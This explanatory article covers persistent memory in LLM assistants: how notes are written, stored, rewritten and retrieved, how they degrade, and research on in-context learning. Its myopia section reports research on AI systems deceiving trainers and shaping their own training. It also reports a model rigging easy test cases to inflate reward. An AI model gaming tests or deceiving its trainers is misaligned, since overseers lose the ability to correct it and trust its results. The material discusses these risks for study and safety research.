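# Persistent memory as a path from an AI system's present outputs to its future inputs

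## What persistent memory is and why it raises a question about time horizons

Persistent memory is any record that outlasts one run of an AI system and can enter its input in a later run. Many assistants built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) now have such a memory. A coding assistant may keep a file of notes about a software project, and a chatbot may keep a profile of its user. The model writes some of these records itself, so part of its input in later runs depends on its earlier output.

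Persistent memory bears on an older question in AI safety research about how far ahead a system looks when it acts. Researchers call a system myopic, or short-sighted, if it acts only for the sake of the task or moment at hand. Some of them hope that myopia could keep advanced systems from deceiving the people who train them. Whether a system that leaves itself notes can be myopic depends a good deal on how the term is defined, though such a system seems like the opposite of a myopic one.

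### A language model in use

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives a plain account of what happens when someone uses a language model. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A fixed rule picks one token, the surrounding program adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. In symbols, the model computes

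p(next token | c; θ)

where c is the context, meaning all the text the model can read while producing its next output, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Use changes c at every step and never changes θ. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is a frozen model.

The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the program has added. A chatbot can refer back to something its user wrote ten minutes ago because the program sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. When the user opens a new conversation, that text is gone, and the old conversation has left the weights unchanged. A session is one such run, from a fresh context to its end.

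For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as functions without memory. It divides an agent, a system that acts and responds to the results of its actions, into the model and a "harness", which is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, calls tools and keeps track of state. For anything to carry over from one session to the next, the harness has to put it into the new context.

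The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia who keeps their old knowledge but cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. They would never learn the small corrections and special cases that an ordinary employee picks up in the first few weeks, so someone would have to keep lengthening the instructions. The essay predicts that this will give developers a strong economic reason to add memory, and the products that now have it support this prediction.

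### The memory store

A memory store is any record that outlasts a session and that the harness can load into a later context. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) lists conversational records, user profiles, reflection traces and database-backed stores as examples, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) adds files, logs and libraries of skills. Four forms are common enough to describe here.

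The simplest form of persistent memory is a notes file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, starts every session with a fresh context, then loads instructions that people have written for the project and notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. A user profile describes a person. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's profile is a summary that the system keeps revising or, in an older version, a list of separate saved items, and users can correct and delete its contents.

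A searchable database can hold far more text than fits in a context, and a program fetches only the passages relevant to the current request. A kept transcript is a record of past conversations. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude in September 2025 to list its tools, the list included one for searching past conversations and one for retrieving recent ones. The model worked directly from the raw exchanges, without a written profile.

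A memory write is any model output that adds to, changes or deletes part of the store. With a notes file, this is usually a separate act, such as a command to create or edit a file. When the store is a kept transcript, every reply is a memory write, including replies the model produced without any computation about a later reader. A system can therefore affect its own later inputs constantly without any planning, which matters for the question of time horizons.

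A causal channel is any route by which a system's present output affects its later input, whether or not anything rewards the system for using it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains what changes when such a channel opens between sessions. If an agent discards everything at the end of each task, its designers can reason about safety one task at a time, concluding that the agent behaves well given a clean prompt and authorized tool calls. Once records persist, that reasoning fails, because checking the current prompt does not help if the problem entered memory months earlier. For example, a stored preference can silently set the details of a later action, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

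### A coding assistant and its note

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant runs the project's tests, and all of them fail with connection errors. After some searching, it finds that the tests need a local database server. It starts one, gets the tests working, and fixes the bug. Just before the session ends, it writes in its notes file that a local database server must be started before running the tests. The next day, the developer opens a new session on another bug. The harness loads the note, and the assistant starts the server first.

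Persistent memory has ordinary uses. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the example of a user asking the assistant to remember that a project's tests require a local instance of Redis, a database program. It also describes Claude saving notes unprompted when the information would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build their own assistants, recommends ending each session on a long software project with an update to a progress log. Systems differ in how they write, store and retrieve such a note, but the basic pattern is that an output at the end of one session becomes an input at the start of another.

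### Sessions, attempts and episodes

Whether the assistant looks beyond the present depends on what "the present" covers. A session, as above, is one run of the model. An attempt is one try at a task, ending in a reset. An episode is a unit of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a program scores a model's actions and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward, and an episode is the stretch of interaction whose rewards training counts together when it adjusts how likely an action is.

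Sessions, attempts and episodes don't always coincide. Suppose developers are training the coding assistant. On Monday it gets three attempts at a bug within one session, and the training program restores the original code after each attempt but leaves the record of earlier attempts in the context. On Tuesday it gets one attempt at a different bug in a new session, with only its note to guide it. That makes two sessions and four attempts. The number of episodes depends on how the developers assign scores to actions. If they credit each action only with the score of its own attempt, there are four episodes. If they add up Monday's three scores and credit the total to everything the assistant did on Monday, then Monday is one episode and Tuesday another. If they also credit Monday's actions with Tuesday's score, a single episode spans both sessions. The transcripts could be identical in all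 three cases.

Episodes can be long. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, Joe Carlsmith considers one that lasts a calendar month, so training adjusts the model based on what an action caused up to a month later. A coding assistant could go through dozens of sessions in that time. Carlsmith also points out that no training process can penalize a model for neglecting the year five trillion, because no feedback from that year will reach the weights. On this account, an episode ends where the causal feedback ends, whatever the developers call an episode.

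By contrast, a frozen model working for a customer has sessions and attempts but no episodes, unless a developer later trains on the records. OpenAI, for example, states that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

The literature uses the word "episode" loosely. Ding and colleagues call an agent "episodic" when it resets after each task, and papers on learning from repeated tries often call each try an episode.

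### The case for myopic systems

Interest in myopia comes from a worry about deception. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, treats deception as a sacrifice of reward now for reward later, and illustrates it with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent, which counts only the current episode, presses the button, while an agent that adds up both episodes refrains because the total is −9. The essay favors the agent that presses, even though most people would call refraining prudent, because the agent that refrains is willing to accept a cost during training in exchange for something it wants afterwards, and deception requires that willingness.

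It might want its goals to stay the same afterwards. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) points out that a system that cares about what happens after its next weight update can influence that update. It might act as its trainers wish so that training changes it as little as possible, or avoid trying actions that it does not want training to reinforce. A system that cares only about the current episode has no such motive. The length of a system's time horizon may also affect how easily developers can spot a problem. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts AI systems that want high reward on the current episode, which would probably be noticeable at first, with systems that want influence, which are harder to detect.

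There is a more practical argument that does not depend on the system having any long-term wishes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action at step t according to the sum

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training of this kind can find plans over several steps that earn high reward in ways the overseers neither want nor understand. A myopic training objective gives an action no credit for rewards after the current step or episode; at the level of single steps, that means setting γ to 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this at Google DeepMind. In one experiment a model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training produced test cases that were correct but trivially easy, which made the second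 step trivial too. Measured reward went up, while the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When the researchers rewarded the first step only for its own merits, including an overseer's judgment of how useful it looked for the work ahead, the trick did not appear.

As with the coding assistant's note, a model writes a text at one stage and works from it at the next. Although the developers would approve of a useful note and not of a rigged set of test cases, both turn the model's output into later input in the same way.

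Myopia has drawbacks, and it doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method also keeps a model from learning good strategies that no overseer could have foreseen, and they do not recommend it for the systems of their day. The method only stops training from encouraging plans that an overseer can't foresee, so a model might still pursue them for some other reason. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that cares only about the current episode but believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If the agent presses the button, its predecessor presumably pressed it too, and the agent ends up with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained too, and it ends up with 0. The agent therefore refrains, as a far-sighted agent would, even though it values only the current episode.

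### Three senses of the word

Some of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several properties. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes three of them.

Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. This would be a serious handicap, because many present tasks require thinking about the future. For example, a model can better predict the next move in a record of a chess game if it works out how the opponent could reply. So even a model rewarded in training only for predicting the next token can do better by computing things about the future, and language models are not myopic in this sense.

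Value myopia means placing no value on future states or rewards. A value-myopic text predictor would care only about the accuracy of its very next prediction. The essay argues that training on next-token prediction does not produce this kind of myopia. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation at each position in a text can draw on computations at earlier positions, so training shapes the earlier ones partly to be useful later. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts about the tower's location at once, although the next word is very likely "is". This farsightedness is within a single text, so it does not show that a model values anything in its next session.

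Consequence-blindness means choosing outputs without regard to what they will cause. In theory, initial training on human-written text has this property. The model's outputs can't change text that already exists, so training never rewards the model for steering a text toward an ending that is easier to predict. The essay notes that this argument is weaker when models train on text that models wrote. It also stresses that consequence-blindness limits behavior very little. A model that predicts what an ambitious person would do next will output ambitious actions, even though they serve no purpose of its own.

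A diligent note alone also doesn't show whether a model cares how later sessions go. A model could write a note about how to run the tests because careful programmers tend to do so at the end of a working day, or because its instructions call for one. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, automatically adds an instruction to record progress and to assume that the context might be reset at any moment. Similarly, an office worker can fill in a handover sheet correctly every evening, thinking carefully about what the next shift will need, without caring how that shift goes.

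Even so, an assistant with a memory store can influence the contents of its notes file, whereas it can't influence the text it learns from in its initial training. What it writes on Monday changes what it reads on Tuesday and how well it does. On one view, this makes the assistant non-myopic by construction, because a system that writes its own future inputs is acting on its future. On another view, being able to write notes doesn't give the assistant a reason to write them for the sake of later sessions, and it becomes non-myopic only when training, selection or a goal of its own favors doing so. Whether it has such an incentive is a separate question with its own formal test.

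## How a note is written, stored and brought back

The system extracts a note from what happened in a session, fits it into the memory store, and later loads it into a new context. At each step, the model, a separate memory manager, or ordinary code that follows fixed rules can make the decision. Which of them decides affects how much of one session's output reaches a later session's input, and in what form.

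### The loop as two update rules

Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let M(i) be the memory store at the start of session i, q(i) the request that opens the session, and c(i) the context. Let h(i) be the session's history, meaning the request, everything the model output, and the results of its tool calls. Two rules then describe the loop:

M(i+1) = U(M(i), h(i))

c(i+1) = q(i+1) + R(M(i+1), q(i+1))

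U is the procedure that updates the store, R is the procedure that retrieves from it, and the plus sign means putting two texts together. Neither rule changes the model's weights. Putting the first rule into the second gives

c(i+1) = q(i+1) + R(U(M(i), h(i)), q(i+1))

Since h(i) includes the model's outputs, this formula describes the causal channel between sessions. If U discards a passage, or R does not return it, the passage has no effect on the next context.

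The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits U into two operations. Formation turns the session's material into candidate entries. Evolution fits the candidates into the store, for example by merging duplicates, settling conflicts or dropping entries of little use. The survey also allows retrieval at any point in a task. An agent that searches its notes halfway through a session applies R again, using its current problem instead of the opening request.

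Before the coding assistant writes its note about the database server, M(1) contains nothing about a database. On Monday the model decides to write the note and chooses its words, and the history h(1) includes the command that writes it. Code saves the file, so M(2) is M(1) plus one line. On Tuesday the harness loads the whole notes file under a fixed rule, so c(2) contains the new request and the note.

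That completes the loop from output to input once, and U then runs again on a history that the note has already influenced. At the end of Tuesday, the model may leave the line alone or tidy it. If it shortens the line to "start the server before testing", the model won't know on Wednesday which server to start.

In many systems, a memory manager writes the notes. The manager is usually a separate call to a language model with its own instructions, which tend to say explicitly that the notes are for future use. One manager, for instance, is prompted to write text that will help the model with the next question. A note can therefore be useful in later sessions even though the model that did the task wrote nothing for a later reader.

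Fixed code can also decide what to forget. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a rule that gives each entry the weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the system last retrieved the entry, η sets how long entries last, and κ sets the shape of the decline. Code removes or archives an entry once w falls below a threshold. Such a rule would drop the database note if nobody worked on the project for long enough, even though the tests would still need the server.

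### Adding, rewriting and looking up

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system in which an agent writes lessons after tasks and reads them before later ones. The collection of lessons is called a playbook. ACE divides the work among three roles, which the same language model can fill under different instructions. The Generator attempts the task. The Reflector reviews the record of the attempt and draws lessons from what worked and what failed. The Curator turns those lessons into short entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, one for how often it proved helpful and one for how often it proved harmful.

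The Curator's instructions, as printed in the paper, allow it only to add entries, not to reword or delete old ones. The code, however, removes entries that mean nearly the same thing as another, and it prunes older or less useful ones when the playbook grows past a set length. The Curator would add the database note as a new line, and the note's "helpful" counter would go up after Tuesday's session. The next task's context then includes the playbook.

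In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) keep the whole store as one text and rewrite it after every question. If x(i) is the question and y(i) the model's answer, the update is

M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), x(i), y(i))

where Cur is a curator, again a language model. This is the first update rule with the history cut down to a question and an answer. The curator never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution deserves a place. Its prompt warns that any earlier content it does not copy into the new version will be lost. A lesson in ACE stays unless code removes it, whereas a lesson in Dynamic Cheatsheet survives only if the curator writes it out again each time.

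A second version of Dynamic Cheatsheet updates the cheatsheet before answering a question instead of after. It fetches the three most similar earlier questions, along with the model's answers to them. The curator then rewrites the cheatsheet with the new question in view, so it can include what the model will need to answer it.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) relies more on retrieval. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, then extracts at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Code appends these to the store with the original request and the full record of the attempt, and nothing merges or removes them afterwards.

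When a new request comes in, a separate model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Code compares this list, u, with the list v for each earlier request by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. By default, the system adds the lessons from the single most similar earlier task to the agent's instructions and leaves the full record of that task in the store. It also instructs the agent to discuss whether to use each lesson before acting, so the model makes the final decision.

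A user profile that the harness loads into every session needs no lookup. In the notation above, R(M, q) = M for every request q. The profile is therefore always present when it is needed, but it is also loaded for requests where it doesn't apply. For example, a line recording that a user likes short answers will affect the response to a request for a detailed legal summary.

An update to the store can change the agent's behavior on requests it already handled well. In *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, Inhar (2026) argues that the amount of change depends on the overlap between what the update touched and what later requests retrieve. A profile loaded in every session has complete overlap, so one bad edit reaches every session. In ReasoningBank, a bad lesson reaches only the sessions whose requests resemble the one that produced it.

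### Errors on the way in

According to Lam and colleagues, errors get into a memory system when it takes in material, consolidates it or retrieves it. They point out that an error in a fixed reference collection affects only the answer that used it, while an error in a store that the agent keeps updating can also carry into the next update.

Errors made when a note is written often start with a wrong judgment about what happened. Ouyang and colleagues checked their system's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on shopping tasks from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. It was right 72.7 percent of the time. More than a quarter of the attempts were mislabeled, so the system could draw lessons about "what worked" from a failure. But when the researchers simulated judges of different quality, the agent's success rate was about the same for any accuracy between 70 and 90 percent, and somewhat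 better with a perfect judge.

ACE also tolerated many harmful lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues prompted the Reflector to produce them deliberately at regular intervals while ACE built a playbook for labeling financial documents. Accuracy was 76.1 percent with one harmful reflection in every five steps, against 78.3 percent with none. It fell below 70.7 percent, the model's accuracy without a playbook, only when every reflection was harmful.

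Details can also be lost at this stage by design. ReasoningBank's instructions call for lessons that apply beyond particular websites and requests. Under such an instruction, the database note might become advice to check that all required services are running before a test. That advice is sensible, but in Tuesday's session the AI system would still have to find out which service to check.

### What repeated rewriting does

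Each time a curator rewrites the notes to add a new lesson, it risks losing old ones. Suzgun and colleagues saw curators replace old content with phrases such as "Previous content [...] preserved", which left only the phrase in memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the cheatsheet was 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7 percent. At the next step the curator cut it to 122 tokens, and the score dropped to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored with no cheatsheet. In a separate test on AppWorld, ACE averaged 70.3 percent with its usual small additions and 56.9 percent without them.

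Memory can also degrade gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind ACE) studied this using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. They picked 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Then they gave the model the correct solutions one puzzle at a time, and the model updated a store of written lessons after each one. After ten rounds of this, GPT-5.4 solved only about 53 percent of the same puzzles with its lessons in context.

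The model still solved about 54 percent of the puzzles and failed on about 46 percent, according to the paper's main text and chart, although the abstract says it "fails on 54%". When the model instead read all the solutions together and wrote its lessons in one pass, it continued to solve all 19. The correct solutions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model turned them into lessons.

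Some of the fall from 100 percent may be due to chance, because puzzles chosen for a perfect score will probably score lower on any retest. A larger test, which gives a fairer idea of the size of the effect, used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory, with an average score of 58.5 percent. After one pass of consolidation the average was 55.1 percent, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. After ten passes it was 38.5 percent, and 13 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. This loss of 20 points is less striking than the fall from 100 percent, but it is still large for notes based on correct solutions.

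To find out which part of the update does the damage, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could do or see when it updated its lessons. The scores are from after 400 steps, with one update per task:

| What the update allows | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Editing existing lessons (the default) | 43.2 |
| Adding lessons only, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Adding and deleting lessons, without editing | 64.0 |
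| Adding lessons only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeping raw records and writing no lessons | 76.6 |

Accuracy rose by 20.8 points when the model could still delete lessons but no longer edit them. Among the versions that could only add lessons, hiding the old ones from the model raised accuracy by 20 points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call editing in place the most damaging single step, but on these figures the influence of old lessons on new ones did about as much harm. The best version with written lessons still scored 6.6 points below the raw records, which suggests that some information is lost the first time the model summarizes them.

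These results apply only roughly to the three designs, because the experiment did not run those systems. Dynamic Cheatsheet edits existing lessons, the approach that did worst in the experiment. ACE's Curator adds new lessons with the old ones in its context, and code prunes the lessons. ReasoningBank extracts each lesson from the latest record alone, although earlier lessons may have affected what the agent did in that record.

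The project page for Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* shows some of the damaged notes. In one run, GPT-5-mini kept updating a lesson about puzzles that require recoloring the largest object. After the first round, the lesson mentioned "max size". After 50 rounds, it referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", and a reader could no longer tell that size mattered. Zhang's explanation is that the model generates each rewrite from the previous one, so the text drifts toward what lessons usually sound like and loses specific details, which are the hardest to predict. This fits the example well, but the experiments measured the decline and did not isolate its cause. Other notes merged rules from different kinds of puzzle, or lost the conditions under which a lesson applied and so stated too broad a rule.

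Giving an agent more control over its memory did not solve the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps of similar puzzles. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40 percent without memory, peaked at 58 and ended at 48, keeping part of its gain.

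### Keeping the raw records

Instead of writing lessons, an agent can keep the records themselves. In another experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave agents two stores, one for raw problems with their solutions and one for written lessons. Some agents had to consolidate every batch of records into lessons and discard the originals. Others could choose whether to keep a record, delete it or consolidate it. Those with a choice filled the raw store quickly, wrote few lessons, and reached about twice the accuracy of the agents that had to consolidate. Agents that could only keep or delete records did as well as those with a choice. When the researchers let an agent read only its lessons, its accuracy fell back to the level without memory.

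Raw records did not win everywhere. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 percent of the time without memory, 90 percent with all the raw records in context, 79 percent with ACE and 58 percent with Dynamic Cheatsheet. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74 percent with ACE and at most 70 with raw records. (Whether playbooks help overall is a separate matter, which depends on how one measures their effect.)

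Suzgun and colleagues got the opposite result on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent with its full history in context and 50 percent with a curated cheatsheet. The quality of the records may explain much of the disagreement, because a curator that discards bad attempts helps more when most attempts are bad. Claude's history consisted of its own answers, and without memory it got fewer than a quarter of these problems right, whereas the ARC-AGI agents were storing correct solutions.

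Raw records also take up space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent can't accumulate them forever, and that it will eventually need some abstraction to transfer what it has learned to new problems. Long before then, the records outgrow the context and the system has to choose which ones to load.

### Errors on the way back

Loading more notes than necessary can hurt performance even when there is room for them. On the WebArena shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time without memory and 49.7 percent with the lessons from one earlier task. With lessons from two, three and four earlier tasks, success fell to 46, 45.5 and 44.4 percent. They suggest that the extra lessons bring in conflicts or noise.

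If a system loads too little, a good note may never come back. ReasoningBank searches by the similarity of requests, and similar requests do not always need the same knowledge. Suppose Monday's request was to fix a crash when a user uploads an empty file, and Tuesday's is to correct dates that appear in the wrong time zone. Both jobs involve running the same tests, so both need the database server. But the store may hold an older task about time zones from another project, which would probably match Tuesday's request better. The database note would then stay in the store while the assistant searched again for the cause of the connection errors. In such a system, whether Monday's output reaches Tuesday's context depends on a request made after the note was written.

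## Whether a model with fixed weights learns from its context

When the coding assistant reads its note on Tuesday, it starts the database server before running the tests, which it would not have done without the note. Its weights have not changed since Monday. Whether it has learned anything depends on how we define learning.

Three criteria cover most of what people expect of learning. The learner's behavior should change because of its experience. The change should depend on what is correct, so that different evidence would have led to different behavior. For example, if the tests had needed a mail server instead of a database, the assistant would have started the mail server. Finally, the change should last beyond the occasion that produced it.

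In-context learning is a change in the behavior of a model with fixed weights, caused by examples or experience in its context. The change does not last on its own, because the context disappears when the session ends. Most of the dispute is about whether the change depends on what is correct.

### Picking up a task from examples

The standard demonstration uses a prompt with a few solved examples of a task, such as a dozen film reviews each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one unlabelled review. The model then adds a label. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, treats this as a new way of learning that researchers still understand poorly.

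Labeling film reviews is weak evidence of learning from context, because a language model already associates praise with the word "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could answer correctly only by working out from the examples in the prompt which word went with which kind of text. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at about chance with 8 billion and with 62 billion weights, and well above chance with 540 billion. The largest model may have learned to tell the two kinds of text apart during training, but it had to get their arbitrary pairing with "foo" and "bar" from the prompt.

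In experiments with numbers, prior knowledge can explain even less of a model's performance. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Garg and colleagues, who trained small transformers on lists of inputs and outputs from many mathematical functions. When given input-output pairs from a new function, these models predicted further outputs about as well as statistical methods designed for the purpose.

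According to Rød and colleagues, the usual explanation goes back to the work on OpenAI's GPT-3 and involves two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the model adapts to the examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. On this view, training produces a general procedure for picking up tasks, and the prompt supplies the data. Similarly, a program that fits a straight line to data runs the same code on every data set, but the line it finds depends on the data. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent a model from learning in principle.

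### A context as a change to the weights

Some researchers make the stronger claim that reading a context amounts to changing the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved a precise version of this claim in *Learning without training* (2025).

A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines the current token with information from earlier tokens and outputs a vector (a list of numbers). A small network then processes this vector, first multiplying it by a table of weights, W. The context reaches this network only through the attention layer's output.

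Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and b its output with the context. The context's effect is the difference d = b − a. With the context, the network's first step gives Wb. To get the same result without the context, the block needs a change to its weights, ΔW, such that

(W + ΔW)a = Wb

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW·a = Wd. As long as a is not zero, one solution is

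ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying this ΔW by a gives Wd, as required, because aᵀa equals |a|². From there on, the network receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is the same. Many other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, which makes it a very simple kind of change.

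For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let a = (1, 1) and b = (3, 1). The first step gives Wa = (3, 4) without the context and Wb = (7, 6) with it. The difference d = b − a is (2, 0), so Wd = (4, 2), and |a|² = 2. The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), so W + ΔW has the rows (4, 3) and (2, 4). Multiplying this matrix by a gives (7, 6), the same result as with the context.

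Real blocks also have a shortcut that carries the attention layer's output past the network, so Dherin and colleagues add a second correction, a vector that accounts for it. When they checked the result on a ten-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the mathematics to every position in a text and to later blocks.

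In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues then adapted it to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. A copy of the model with altered weights and no prompt produced the same text.

This result does not show that reading a prompt is a form of training. In ordinary use, the computer never calculates ΔW, and the stored weights do not change. Goldwaser and colleagues could calculate ΔW only after running the model with the full context and recording its internal values.

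Each ΔW also works for only one token. Suppose that for the next token a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 1). The block should produce Wb = (5, 5), but the matrix from the example above gives (4, 2). Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated the weights for every token of the forecast. Dherin and colleagues found a single change that approximates the effect of a context on many queries, but they tested it only on a one-block transformer doing linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to data).

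More importantly, the equivalence holds for any weights, including the random weights of a model before training, and for any prompt, including a useful note, a false note or gibberish. It therefore doesn't show whether the model's behavior depends on what is correct.

Dherin and colleagues also express the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce a measure of error. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written this way if one chooses a measure of error that fits it.

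Two narrower results provide better evidence of learning. For a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, processing the examples in its context is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared error of those examples. In an experiment on linear regression, a trained transformer's implicit weight changes reduced the error on new cases in much the same way as actual training on the same examples. These results show that a transformer can learn from its context in a substantial sense, at least on simple numerical tasks.

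### What happens when the labels are wrong

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models prompts with 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though they tested the largest models on only six. Wrong labels should mislead a model that learns a task from its examples, but accuracy generally fell by no more than five points. The examples still helped because they showed which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect, and how to format an answer.

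Min and colleagues concluded that the models learned a task only if learning is defined to include adapting to the format and the kind of text, and predicting more accurately as a result. The models did not learn it in the narrower sense of picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar view through theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. In their mathematical model, training covers a mixture of tasks, and the examples in a prompt mostly identify which of those tasks the user wants.

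Random labels are a mild test, however, because with two possible labels about half of them are still correct. Reversing every label is a harsher test, because a model that follows the examples should then get nearly everything wrong. Wei and colleagues tried this on several families of models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with reversed ones, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Small models mostly kept giving the answers they had learned in training.

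Later work supports the finding that labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made performance significantly worse. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed on other models that reversed labels affect larger models more.

Whether a model can learn reversed labels depends on more than its size. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed reversed labels on film reviews about half the time, no better than chance. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion weights could learn reversed labels in tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Training also matters. With all labels reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent, while versions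 of PaLM trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance.

These experiments also show that "correct" is ambiguous when asking whether a change tracks what is correct. A model that follows reversed labels does the task in its prompt correctly but mislabels the film reviews. Similarly, a model that can accept a true note from memory that contradicts its training can also accept a false one.

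Identifying a familiar task also cannot explain everything that a note does. The assistant probably learned in training how to start a database server, and the note may simply prompt it to use that skill. But the assistant could not have learned in training that this developer's tests need one.

### Copying an example or combining definitions

A model can answer correctly by copying something nearby in the prompt or by working out what the whole prompt implies. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which these two methods give different answers. The prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one example, "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the missing one, "big many wug". Combining the definitions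 gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

Of the 17 models tested, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B, an older model with 12 billion weights, copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B show how the ability develops during training. At first, the ending in the closest example had the most influence on the model's answer. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the word in the question that called for a different ending became more influential than the example's ending. The model did not beat chance on a four-way choice until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the answer without seeing options until about 3.6 trillion.

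Yang and colleagues also taught the skill. They continued training a small model, replacing 3 percent of its training text with artificial documents that contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them. By the end, the model wrote the missing form almost every time. But similar training did not generally improve larger models' performance on other tasks that require combining instructions.

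A result about one kind of "in-context learning" may therefore not apply to other kinds. The assistant can use a note that says how to start the server just by copying from it. But if one note says the tests need the server and another says the project has moved to a different database program, the assistant has to combine the two notes to start the right server. The task of Yang and colleagues does not measure how well today's largest models combine notes, but it shows why success at copying would not guarantee success at combining.

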